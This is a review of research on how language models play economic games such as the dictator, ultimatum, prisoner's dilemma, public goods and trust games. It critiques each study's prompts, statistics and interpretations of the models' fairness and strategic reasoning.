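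The sizes of these estimates are doubtful. For offers below half the pot, raising the offer by a tenth of the pot multiplies its probability by exp(0.1·(2β − 1)/λ). Above half, the multiplier is exp(−0.1·(1 + 2α)/λ). The offers therefore determine only the ratios (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, not the separate values of α, β and λ. For example, the ratios are 5 and 20 both when β = 0.75, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 and when β = 1, α = 1.5 and λ = 0.2, so the two sets of values predict the same offers. The reported sizes must depend partly on the fitting procedure as well as on the models' behavior.

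A β above 1 also implies, oddly, that a player who is ahead would throw away a dollar even if nobody received it, because the player values narrowing the gap more than the dollar. Cook and colleagues didn't give the models that choice. If inequity aversion is the right explanation, the offers do support the weaker claim that β is above 1/2 for most of these models. Both human averages are below 1/2.

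### Disguising the game

Cook and colleagues then kept the payoffs and changed the story. In one version, a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, or close it at full market value if the buyer refuses. The discount serves as the gift, so the trader earns most by offering none. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero, and OLMo 2's fell from about half to around a tenth or less. In another version, a traveler with leftover yen can sell it at a discount to someone who is moving to Japan. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 offered roughly 13% to 16%, but the ordinary Phi 4 still offered about half. Other stories raised offers. Gemma 3, which never gave anything in the plain game, suggested some rent reduction when advising a landlord.

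A preference over the two players' money can't explain these shifts, since the money was the same. The models may follow a norm of sharing that applies to windfalls but not to trades. They may also have a selective social preference, caring less about an institutional buyer than about a person. Or they may recognize the dictator game and repeat what they have read about it. Cook and colleagues take this possibility seriously because the disguises seemed to steer the models' reasoning away from the academic literature. The yen version counts against the selective social preference. People usually treat a best friend better than an acquaintance, but it made no detectable difference which of the two the buyer was to the user.

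Changing the models' internal activity also shifted their offers. Cook and colleagues ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity, which they call a control vector. Adding this vector back at a chosen strength moved dictator offers toward zero or toward half, depending on the direction. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 offered an equal split. The vector came from the currency version of the game but also worked in the plain version, so its effect isn't limited to one story. But because it was built from instructions, adding it may amount to giving the model the same instruction in another way. Assigning personas had much less effect, and only Gemma 3 changed its offers much across the 60 personas tested.

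The same paper includes a job-search task with no other player. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a job offer at a permanent wage, and can accept the offer or wait for a better one. The standard prompt told the model to maximize lifetime income. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the benefit, though the larger ones did so less often. Where a model's choices were consistent enough to estimate how it discounted future income, it usually valued the next day's income at only 20% to 80% of the current day's. The models had no one to share with in this task, so they must have lost income through errors or impatience. The same causes may explain some of the money they gave up as dictators.

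### Ultimatum offers above half

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, tested six models in the ultimatum game with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human, and the other player was either a human or another AI. Each combination ran 50 times, always in a fresh conversation. The prompts described the game and asked for a decision with reasons, but didn't tell the model to maximize anything. Five of the models were open, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

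| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behavior into three modes. In "Spock mode", a model offers almost nothing and accepts almost any offer. In "human mode", it shares roughly as people do and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half. Most models changed modes with the situation, so averages conceal much of the variation. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% at the smallest stake when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a human.

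Inequity aversion can't explain an offer of more than half, because such an offer costs the proposer money and leaves them with less than the other player. The proposer might value the other player's money more than their own, or might have an exaggerated fear of rejection. The models' stated reasons fit the second explanation better. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to another AI to maximize the chance of a non-zero payoff. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such reasons don't reliably show how a model reached its offer.

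Two models also kept less for themselves as proposers than they said they would accept as responders. Llama 3.2 kept 32% on average and gave 36% as its minimum, while Mistral's figures were 38% and 47%. The same α therefore can't explain both the offers and the minimums. The minimums are weaker evidence than actual rejections, because the models only named a threshold and never had to turn down a particular offer.

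Raising the pot tenfold lowered offers by 5 to 13 percentage points in four of the models, raised them by about 6 points in Gemma 3, and made no difference to GPT-5 mini. Under inequity aversion, the size of the pot shouldn't affect the share offered, because every term grows in proportion to the pot. A fixed penalty for breaking a norm would matter less as the pot grew, which fits the four models whose offers fell. But offers would also fall if the models predicted that responders reject less often when more money is at stake, as people do. Four models also offered more to humans than to AIs, while Gemma 3 offered much less to humans.

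To measure the cost of these offers, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that human responders accept any offer of at least 25%, and that AI responders accept any offer at or above the proposing model's own average minimum. A proposer dividing $10 with a human can therefore earn at most $7.50. An equal split earns $5, a third less than the maximum. When the models played for themselves against an AI, the share of the maximum they gave up ranged from 8% for GPT-5 mini to 96% for Llama 3.3 70B.

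Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models don't seek to maximize expected payoff, and suggest that training for helpfulness has made them too generous. But their measure counts any offer below the assumed minimum as a total loss, so stingy offers also raise the forgone share. When GPT-5 mini advised a human who faced another human, it forwent about 92% because it recommended offering only a few percent. Its stated reason was that a rational responder would accept any positive amount. It may well have been trying to maximize the payoff but misjudged what people would accept.

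### The same models in both games

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), published through the labor economics network IZA, reports how ten models played both games. The researchers adapted the instructions of a 2011 experiment in villages in northeast India, with pots from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and collected up to 1,500 decisions per model in each game. The figures below are averages across the five pot sizes.

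| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The names follow the paper, but the software identifiers in its appendix are those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.)

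The first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, as strategic reasoning requires. Claude Opus gave almost nothing as a dictator and about a fifth of the pot as a proposer, roughly as a player would if they wanted money and expected low offers to be refused. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also offered more as proposers, but as dictators they still gave away a third and a fifth of the pot, respectively, even though they were told in the prompt that the smallest gift would earn them the most. They were also told to answer as if they were human, so their gifts could be imitations of human generosity.

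The other five offered less when the responder could refuse, which a stable preference over the outcomes should not produce. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish the two games, but the wording may have contributed. Both prompts included advice to make the lowest offer if the goal was money, but the ultimatum prompt included a longer argument for doing so, on the grounds that a responder who wanted money would accept any positive amount. A model that followed instructions more closely when they came with more supporting argument would show the same reversal.

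Newer models were not consistently more strategic or more selfish. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, shows the reversal, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly does not. Sonnet's dictator gifts are hard to fit with any simple utility function. As the pot grew from 20 to 200,000 rupees, Sonnet gave 50%, 50%, 20%, 35% and 50%. GPT-5.1's gifts showed a similar dip at middle stakes, falling from 46% to 13% before rising to 47%. The villagers' ultimatum offers fell steadily from 24% at the smallest stake to 12% at 20,000 rupees. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers also fell steadily, and they were much lower than the villagers'.

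The ultimatum prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated that instruction at the end, average offers rose by about 21 percentage points for Claude Opus and 30 for Kimi K1.5, while Sonnet's fell by about 7. The repetition gave no new information about the payoffs or the responder. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests how such a cue can affect offers. With 20 rupees to divide, it alternated between offers of 1, 5, 8 and 10 while considering whether the user wanted a human answer or the one from game theory. An offer reached this way is better evidence of how the model interpreted the request than of how it values rupees.

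## Prisoner's dilemmas, public goods and trust games

Unlike a player who gives away 30 tokens in a dictator game, a player who cooperates in a repeated game can often recover the loss, because the other player may return the favor in the next round. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore poor evidence of fairness or helpfulness unless the experimenter can show that it didn't increase the player's total payoff.

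### When cooperation pays

Take the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that after each round another round follows with probability δ. The opponent plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. Cooperation earns at least as much when

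3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Against this opponent, a player who wants nothing but points should cooperate whenever the game is more likely than not to continue.

Announcing the number of rounds weakens this motive but doesn't remove it. Suppose both players have cooperated in the first eight of ten rounds. A selfish player thinks its opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability p and will otherwise defect in both remaining rounds. Cooperating in round nine and defecting in round ten earns 8 points against tit-for-tat and 1 against a defector, for an average of 1 + 7p. Defecting in both rounds earns 6 against tit-for-tat and 2 against a defector, for an average of 2 + 4p. Cooperating in round nine is therefore better if p is above 1/3.

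In round ten, defection earns more for any p. An agent only needs to know that no round follows to see this; it doesn't need backward induction. The last round of a game of known length is therefore a much better test than the earlier rounds.

### Repeated games before the last-round test

Akata and colleagues also used games of known length in 2023, but focused mainly on retaliation. They matched GPT-4 with a scripted opponent that defected in round one and cooperated from then on, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. When they told GPT-4 in advance what the opponent would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against an opponent that cooperates regardless. Relabeling the options or replacing points with dollars or coins didn't make GPT-4 any more likely to cooperate after the opponent's defection. But when they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it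 resumed cooperating in round three.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had three models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. These opponents didn't react to the models' moves, so cooperating always earned fewer points than defecting. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the rest of the text, told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and forgave readily when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. They either gave up points despite the instruction or didn't work out that their opponent wasn't reacting. They answered most comprehension questions with at least 80% accuracy, but those questions covered the rules and the record of play, not the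 opponent's strategy.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 scripted strategies, many of which date back to the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began in 1980. Some games lasted 50 announced rounds. Others had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.95 and cooperation was easy to justify on selfish grounds. The models reportedly did as well as the best scripted strategies or better. They rarely defected first, but they retaliated when provoked and sometimes forgave.

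This adds little to the case for fairness. The prompt called the game an "iterated prisoner's dilemma" and the moves "cooperate" and "defect", so a model trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments could have reproduced tit-for-tat, which won the first one. Singh and colleagues also measured success partly by matches won. With these payoffs, the difference between two players' scores is always five times the difference in how often they defected. The player who defected more therefore always wins the match, and tit-for-tat can never win because it never defects more than its opponent.

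Singh and colleagues compared the models with only ten people, and they report the result inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that the models adapted more slowly than people after an opponent changed strategy, but in the results section the models took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4. They don't name the models. Half of their design had a known last round, but they report no separate result for it.

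### Twenty-five models in a known last round

Affonso does report one. His 25 models come from seven developers, and their 38 games include ten that he classes as cooperation games, among them four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. He used no system prompt, and neither his description of the prompts nor his printed example contains an instruction to maximize points. The models therefore had to infer what to aim for. (With such an instruction, the models in *CoopEval* defected throughout their one-shot games.)

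Average cooperation in these games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows nine of the models for which Affonso reports results by round. All figures are percentages of moves, and the last two columns show how often a model cooperated right after its opponent cooperated or defected.

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
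|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
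| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its ninth rounds but in none of its 61 final (tenth) rounds. Pursuing points explains both results, and the sudden change shows that the model kept track of the game's length. Without the final round, its record would have looked like good evidence of a cooperative norm. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved in much the same way.

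Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 last rounds, about as often as in round nine. Trying to maximize points can't explain this unless the model misunderstood the games. General incompetence is unlikely, because all 25 models scored fairly similarly on games of coordination and strategic reasoning. Opus also used the word "fairness" far more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5 Nano did, though stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced a choice. Affonso attributes last-round cooperation to Anthropic's frontier models as a group, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in the last round.

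Affonso's 57% also pools all his cooperation games, not just the prisoner's dilemma. In one of them, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Restraint isn't a dominated action in that game, even in the last round.

### What reciprocity rules out

The last two columns of the table narrow down which utility could describe Claude's play. In the J-and-F game, cooperating with an expected defector requires a smaller weight w on the other player's points than cooperating with an expected cooperator, so a player whose w is high enough to repay cooperation should also cooperate with defectors. The same holds for a fixed norm cost k. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves but after fewer than 5% of their defections, so neither utility fits well if Opus 4.6 expected defectors to defect again.

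The behavior is consistent with inequity aversion, a norm of cooperating only with people who cooperate, or reproducing tit-for-tat, which would also cooperate in round ten with an opponent that had just cooperated. Before the last round, retaliation can also be a selfish tactic to bring the opponent back into line. Last-round choices sorted by the opponent's previous move would settle whether the retaliation was tactical, but Affonso averages them over opponents. If opponents cooperated as often in round nine as in the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated in round ten with roughly 77% of those that had just cooperated.

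Affonso uses these two rates to sort models into types. "Strict reciprocators", including all the Claude models in the table, usually repay cooperation and seldom forgive defection. "Grudge-holders", mainly the Gemini 3 models, forgive less than 3% of the time. He compares grudge-holders to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after a defection. To tell the two strategies apart, he would need to check how a model responds when a former defector starts cooperating again. By his own thresholds, GPT-4.1 should also be a grudge-holder, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

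"Unconditional defectors" such as GPT-5 Nano defect whatever the opponent does. Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after the opponent defects (22% of the time) than after the opponent cooperates (14%). None of the utility functions in the earlier table predicts this pattern, and an opponent who noticed it would benefit from defecting.

### Changes between model generations

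Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 29% in Gemini 2.5 and 57% in Gemini 3. Improving capabilities alone can't explain both trends.

The trends are less consistent across each company's full range of models. Cooperation among OpenAI's larger models fell from 54% in GPT-4.1 to 23% in GPT-5.3, then rose to 48% in GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso describes the decline at OpenAI as 33-fold, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is in a smaller size class. Between Mini models, cooperation fell eightfold.

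Comparisons between expensive and cheap models are less reliable, because the nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, while the other 16 also played each other and themselves, and so met many defectors. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, averaged 40% cooperation, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in the previous round before only 50% of its moves, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. After round one, Haiku cooperated 37% of the time and Opus 68%. If Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as before, but its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time. The difference in opponents' moves could therefore account for nearly half the gap, although a model's own moves partly determine how its opponents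 behave.

Each frontier model also played each combination of game and opponent only once. The two parts of the design should have produced about 57,900 games, but Affonso reports 51,906 and puts unreadable replies at under 1%. The missing games weren't spread evenly, so the models didn't all face the same tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 90 cooperation games, Opus 4.6 has 72 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 56. Missing games are unlikely to explain a last-round gap as wide as 57% against zero. The gap could depend on the bare prompt, though, because Affonso planned versions with other cover stories and stated goals but didn't run them at scale.

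### Trust games

Affonso's index of trusting behavior runs from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The index is weaker evidence of fairness than last-round cooperation is. An investor profits from sending tokens whenever the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum. In a repeated trust game, the trustee has a selfish reason to return that much, because this encourages the investor to send more. Returning tokens in a known last round would be a better test, because the trustee gains nothing by it.

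Models that show high trust don't always cooperate often. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59 on trust but cooperated in only 20% of its moves in the cooperation games.

### Public goods with optional sanctions

Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally within the group. Each copy also received a further 20 tokens, which members of one group could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the other member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

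Each player ends the round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes or punishes, and with 52 if everyone contributes everything. The table shows averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini (high), which had one run each. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
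| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The first four are conventional models, and the rest are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues group the models by how their contributions changed over time. The conventional models settled into high contributions, while contributions in o1-mini's group declined toward zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed roughly fixed amounts, such as 10 tokens, and the remaining two models fluctuated. People in the original human experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and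 punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished.

The three versions of o3-mini differ only in how much reasoning effort they use, and more effort went with higher contributions, contrary to what the study's title suggests about reasoning. Payoffs fell as effort rose, because of punishment. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so without punishment the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For GPT-4o, which never punished, this formula gives 48.2, and the actual figure is 48.1. For o3-mini (high), it gives 47.5, over 10 tokens more than the model earned.

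The prompts stated no goal, but they weren't entirely neutral. They included an instruction to reason deeply about the best strategy, along with each player's running total and its rank in earlier rounds. They also gave no final round, so a contribution could always be meant to earn future rewards or other players' goodwill. Llama 3.3 70B justified one full contribution as raising the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so unless rewards made up the difference, the model was mistaken about its payoff rather than knowingly sacrificing it. When GPT-4o sorted the models' explanations for their contributions, about 85% of those from the cooperative models cited maximizing payoffs, compared with 51% for o1-mini.

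Changing the multiplier gives a rough test of motives. Leaving sanctions aside, suppose a player in a group of seven values each token that others receive at a constant w times one of its own. It should contribute if w is above 0.81 with a multiplier of 1.2, above 0.56 with 1.6 and above 0.30 with 2.5. Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens at all three multipliers, which fits either a large w or a fixed rule of contributing nearly everything. o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% to 7% when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, which no positive w predicts. Each variation was run only once, though, so this drop may be noise.

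### Reasoning in one-shot games

One-shot games remove the possibility of future rewards. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning models with their conventional counterparts, having each model play each game 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and o1 only 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its "Thinking" version 3. Extended thinking made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated 100 times without it and 96 times with it. DeepSeek's V3 cooperated 3 times, and its reasoning model R1 never did.

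Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason before playing a public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps first, and asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%. They interpret this as reflection producing greed, as some psychologists believe it does in people. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in their example the last one was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a step is partly obeying its own instruction to be selfish.

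Greed also doesn't explain the reasoning models' other choices. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the dilemma or the public goods game, but as dictator it gave away 28% of its money. When it watched one player treat another badly and could pay to punish the offender, it did so 100 times out of 100. Gemini's Thinking version did so 81 times and o1 59 times. A player who wanted only points would never pay for this in a one-shot game. Perhaps these models reproduce the textbook solution when they recognize a famous dilemma and follow norms otherwise. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49% as dictator but cooperated in only 3 of its 100 prisoner's dilemmas. The explanation there may be simpler, because a player who dislikes being ahead but expects the other to defect would do much the same.

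Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game without telling the players the number of rounds. Groups of four o1 models earned 740 points on average, and groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players it exploited, but everyone earned less as the share of o1 players grew. If o1 was trying to earn points, its strategy worked well relative to its partners but poorly in absolute terms.

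Affonso didn't find the same effect of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time without its thinking mode and 39% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29% of the time without it and 27% with it. However, the models also wrote out reasons before choosing when thinking mode was off, so both conditions involved some reasoning.

Changing partners every round also reduces the selfish motive to cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the prompt stated that the opponent would change, but several open models still cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people.

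High rates like these can depend heavily on the setup. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas but in only 13% of Affonso's first rounds. The opponents' play can't explain the drop, since none had moved yet, and the nine rounds still to come gave the model more reason to cooperate than a one-shot game does. The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the prompts, the exact payoffs and the other games in Affonso's average.

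## Changing the instruction, the wording or the stakes

Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation rate was 96% in one experiment and 13% in another, but the experiments differed in several ways. Experimenters learn more by changing one part of the prompt at a time, such as the sentence that sets the goal, the description of the other player, the size of the payoffs, or the character the model is told to play.

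### An instruction to maximize points

Tewolde and colleagues stated the goal explicitly near the top of each game prompt: "Your objective is to maximize your total points received in the game". The prompt then refers to the rules below, calls the moves A0 and A1, lists the payoffs, and asks for a probability for each move. A program draws the move from those probabilities.

In the one-shot games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. Its cooperation looks more like a mistake than generosity, because Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant move and then randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable", which helps in rock-paper-scissors but only loses points in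 a one-shot dilemma.

Gemini 3 Flash played once with reasoning and once with an instruction to return only its decision, and it defected both times, so extended reasoning doesn't explain the defection. The models that wrote out their reasons almost never mentioned equality or social norms.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took part in Affonso's experiment, where the prompt didn't say what to aim for. There it cooperated in every first round and in 32% of the rounds it knew were last. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot dilemmas. Too much else changed to attribute the difference to the objective sentence. In Affonso's experiment, Claude had already played nine rounds against its opponent when it reached the last one, and it chose a move instead of stating probabilities. Affonso's payoffs also made mutual cooperation worth 2 points more than mutual defection, compared with 1 point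 more in Tewolde and colleagues' dilemma. In people, this gap is the most consistent influence on cooperation.

An instruction to seek points does not always produce selfish play either. In Fontana and colleagues' games, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 received such an instruction and still cooperated more than people typically do.

### A two-by-two test

A fairly cheap experiment would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the setting. It would keep the models, payoffs, opponents and move labels the same and run four versions of the game, one-shot and repeated with a random end, each with and without the objective sentence. Three explanations of the one-shot defection predict different patterns of cooperation across these versions.

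| Explanation | One-shot, no objective | One-shot, objective | Repeated, no objective | Repeated, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models seek points with or without the sentence | low | low | high | high |
| The sentence overrides a norm or social preference | high | low | high | high |
| The sentence makes models recite "defect" as the textbook answer | high | low | high | low |

Tewolde and colleagues gave the models an objective in both one-shot and repeated games. In the repeated games, the same players faced each other again with an 80% chance of another round each time. Averaged over all four dilemmas, their payoff was 59% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the repeated games, compared with 7% in the one-shot games. The models changed their play when cooperation became profitable, which is evidence against simple recitation.

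The other two explanations predict different results only in the one-shot game without an objective. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated there and defected once the sentence stating an objective was added, that sentence would be the cause, but the experimenter still wouldn't know whether it had overridden a social norm or a guess about what the user wanted. The sentence tells the model both which points to pursue and what the user wants, and a model with no norm of its own might have cooperated only because it guessed that the user hoped for a decent answer. Adding a version with a different goal, such as maximizing the two players' combined points, would at least show whether models adopt whatever goal the prompt gives them.

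### An opponent who decides alike

Even with the objective sentence in place, changing how the opponent is described can make most models cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same one-shot dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the prompt, they defined similarity as how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same problem, and reminded the model that both were still trying to maximize their own points.

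Without the added lines, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the lines, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as the score rose further.

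A selfish player can justify this switch. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. The threshold is the same if the other player otherwise cooperates with probability p, because both averages rise by 2p(1 − b).

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player may reason this way. According to causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't affect the other player's move, so defection remains dominant however similar the two players are. According to evidential decision theory, a player should also consider what its choice indicates about the other player's. If two players nearly always choose alike, one player's choice to cooperate is good evidence that the other is cooperating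 too. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini follows the causal argument and concludes that both players will defect because both will see that defection dominates. Claude Haiku makes the same argument in some replies at 100% similarity, which may explain why its cooperation collapsed there. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models tended to favor the evidential view.

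So a model that cooperates in a one-shot game may be pursuing its own points. Neither a constant weight on the other player's points nor a fixed penalty for breaking a norm can explain the switch, because in this game either one would make the model cooperate at every similarity score or at none. Inequity aversion could explain it if a high score made the model expect cooperation, and so could a norm of cooperating with players who cooperate.

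Kundu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for the selfish calculation. First, they had another model sort the written reasons. Personal gain featured prominently at every similarity score, arguments that similar players will choose alike appeared in up to 96% of replies at high scores, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The second, more convincing evidence comes from changing the payoffs. If the other player's cooperation is worth 3 points more, mutual cooperation yields 5 points and the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/5. With 7 points more, it falls to about 1/10. In line with these thresholds, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%. Gemini's switch to cooperation also became sharper when it was allowed more reasoning, as a calculation would predict.

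The same arithmetic doesn't predict how most of the models play the three-player public goods game, though. Each token a player contributes costs them half a token, and each token another player contributes gains them half a token. If each of the other two matches a decision to contribute with probability b, contributing brings an expected gain of b tokens at a cost of 1/2, so the threshold is again 1/2. But only Gemini contributed at high rates at similarity scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude Haiku didn't contribute at all. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity both of the others will follow only a quarter of the time. The models may have reasoned this way, but it isn't a good reason to defect, because one matching player still brings half the gain of two.

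The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. A player who is 70% similar is 30% different, but when the prompt reported difference instead of similarity, Claude Haiku always defected and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude Haiku also cooperated when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone plays. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated those scores as noise, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

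Gemini therefore seems to calculate well with the similarity score, though it has no evidence that the score is accurate. It may accept any score it is given. The prompt also introduces the score with the words "Here is the twist", which strongly suggests that the score should change the answer.

### Rankings in place of points

Kundu and colleagues also replaced the points in the prompt with a preference ranking. The prompt ranks the four outcomes for the model, from defecting while the other player cooperates (most preferred) to cooperating while the other player defects (least preferred), and includes a similar ranking for the other player. This comes closer than a payoff table to writing a utility into the prompt, because a preference ranking is supposed to reflect everything the model cares about.

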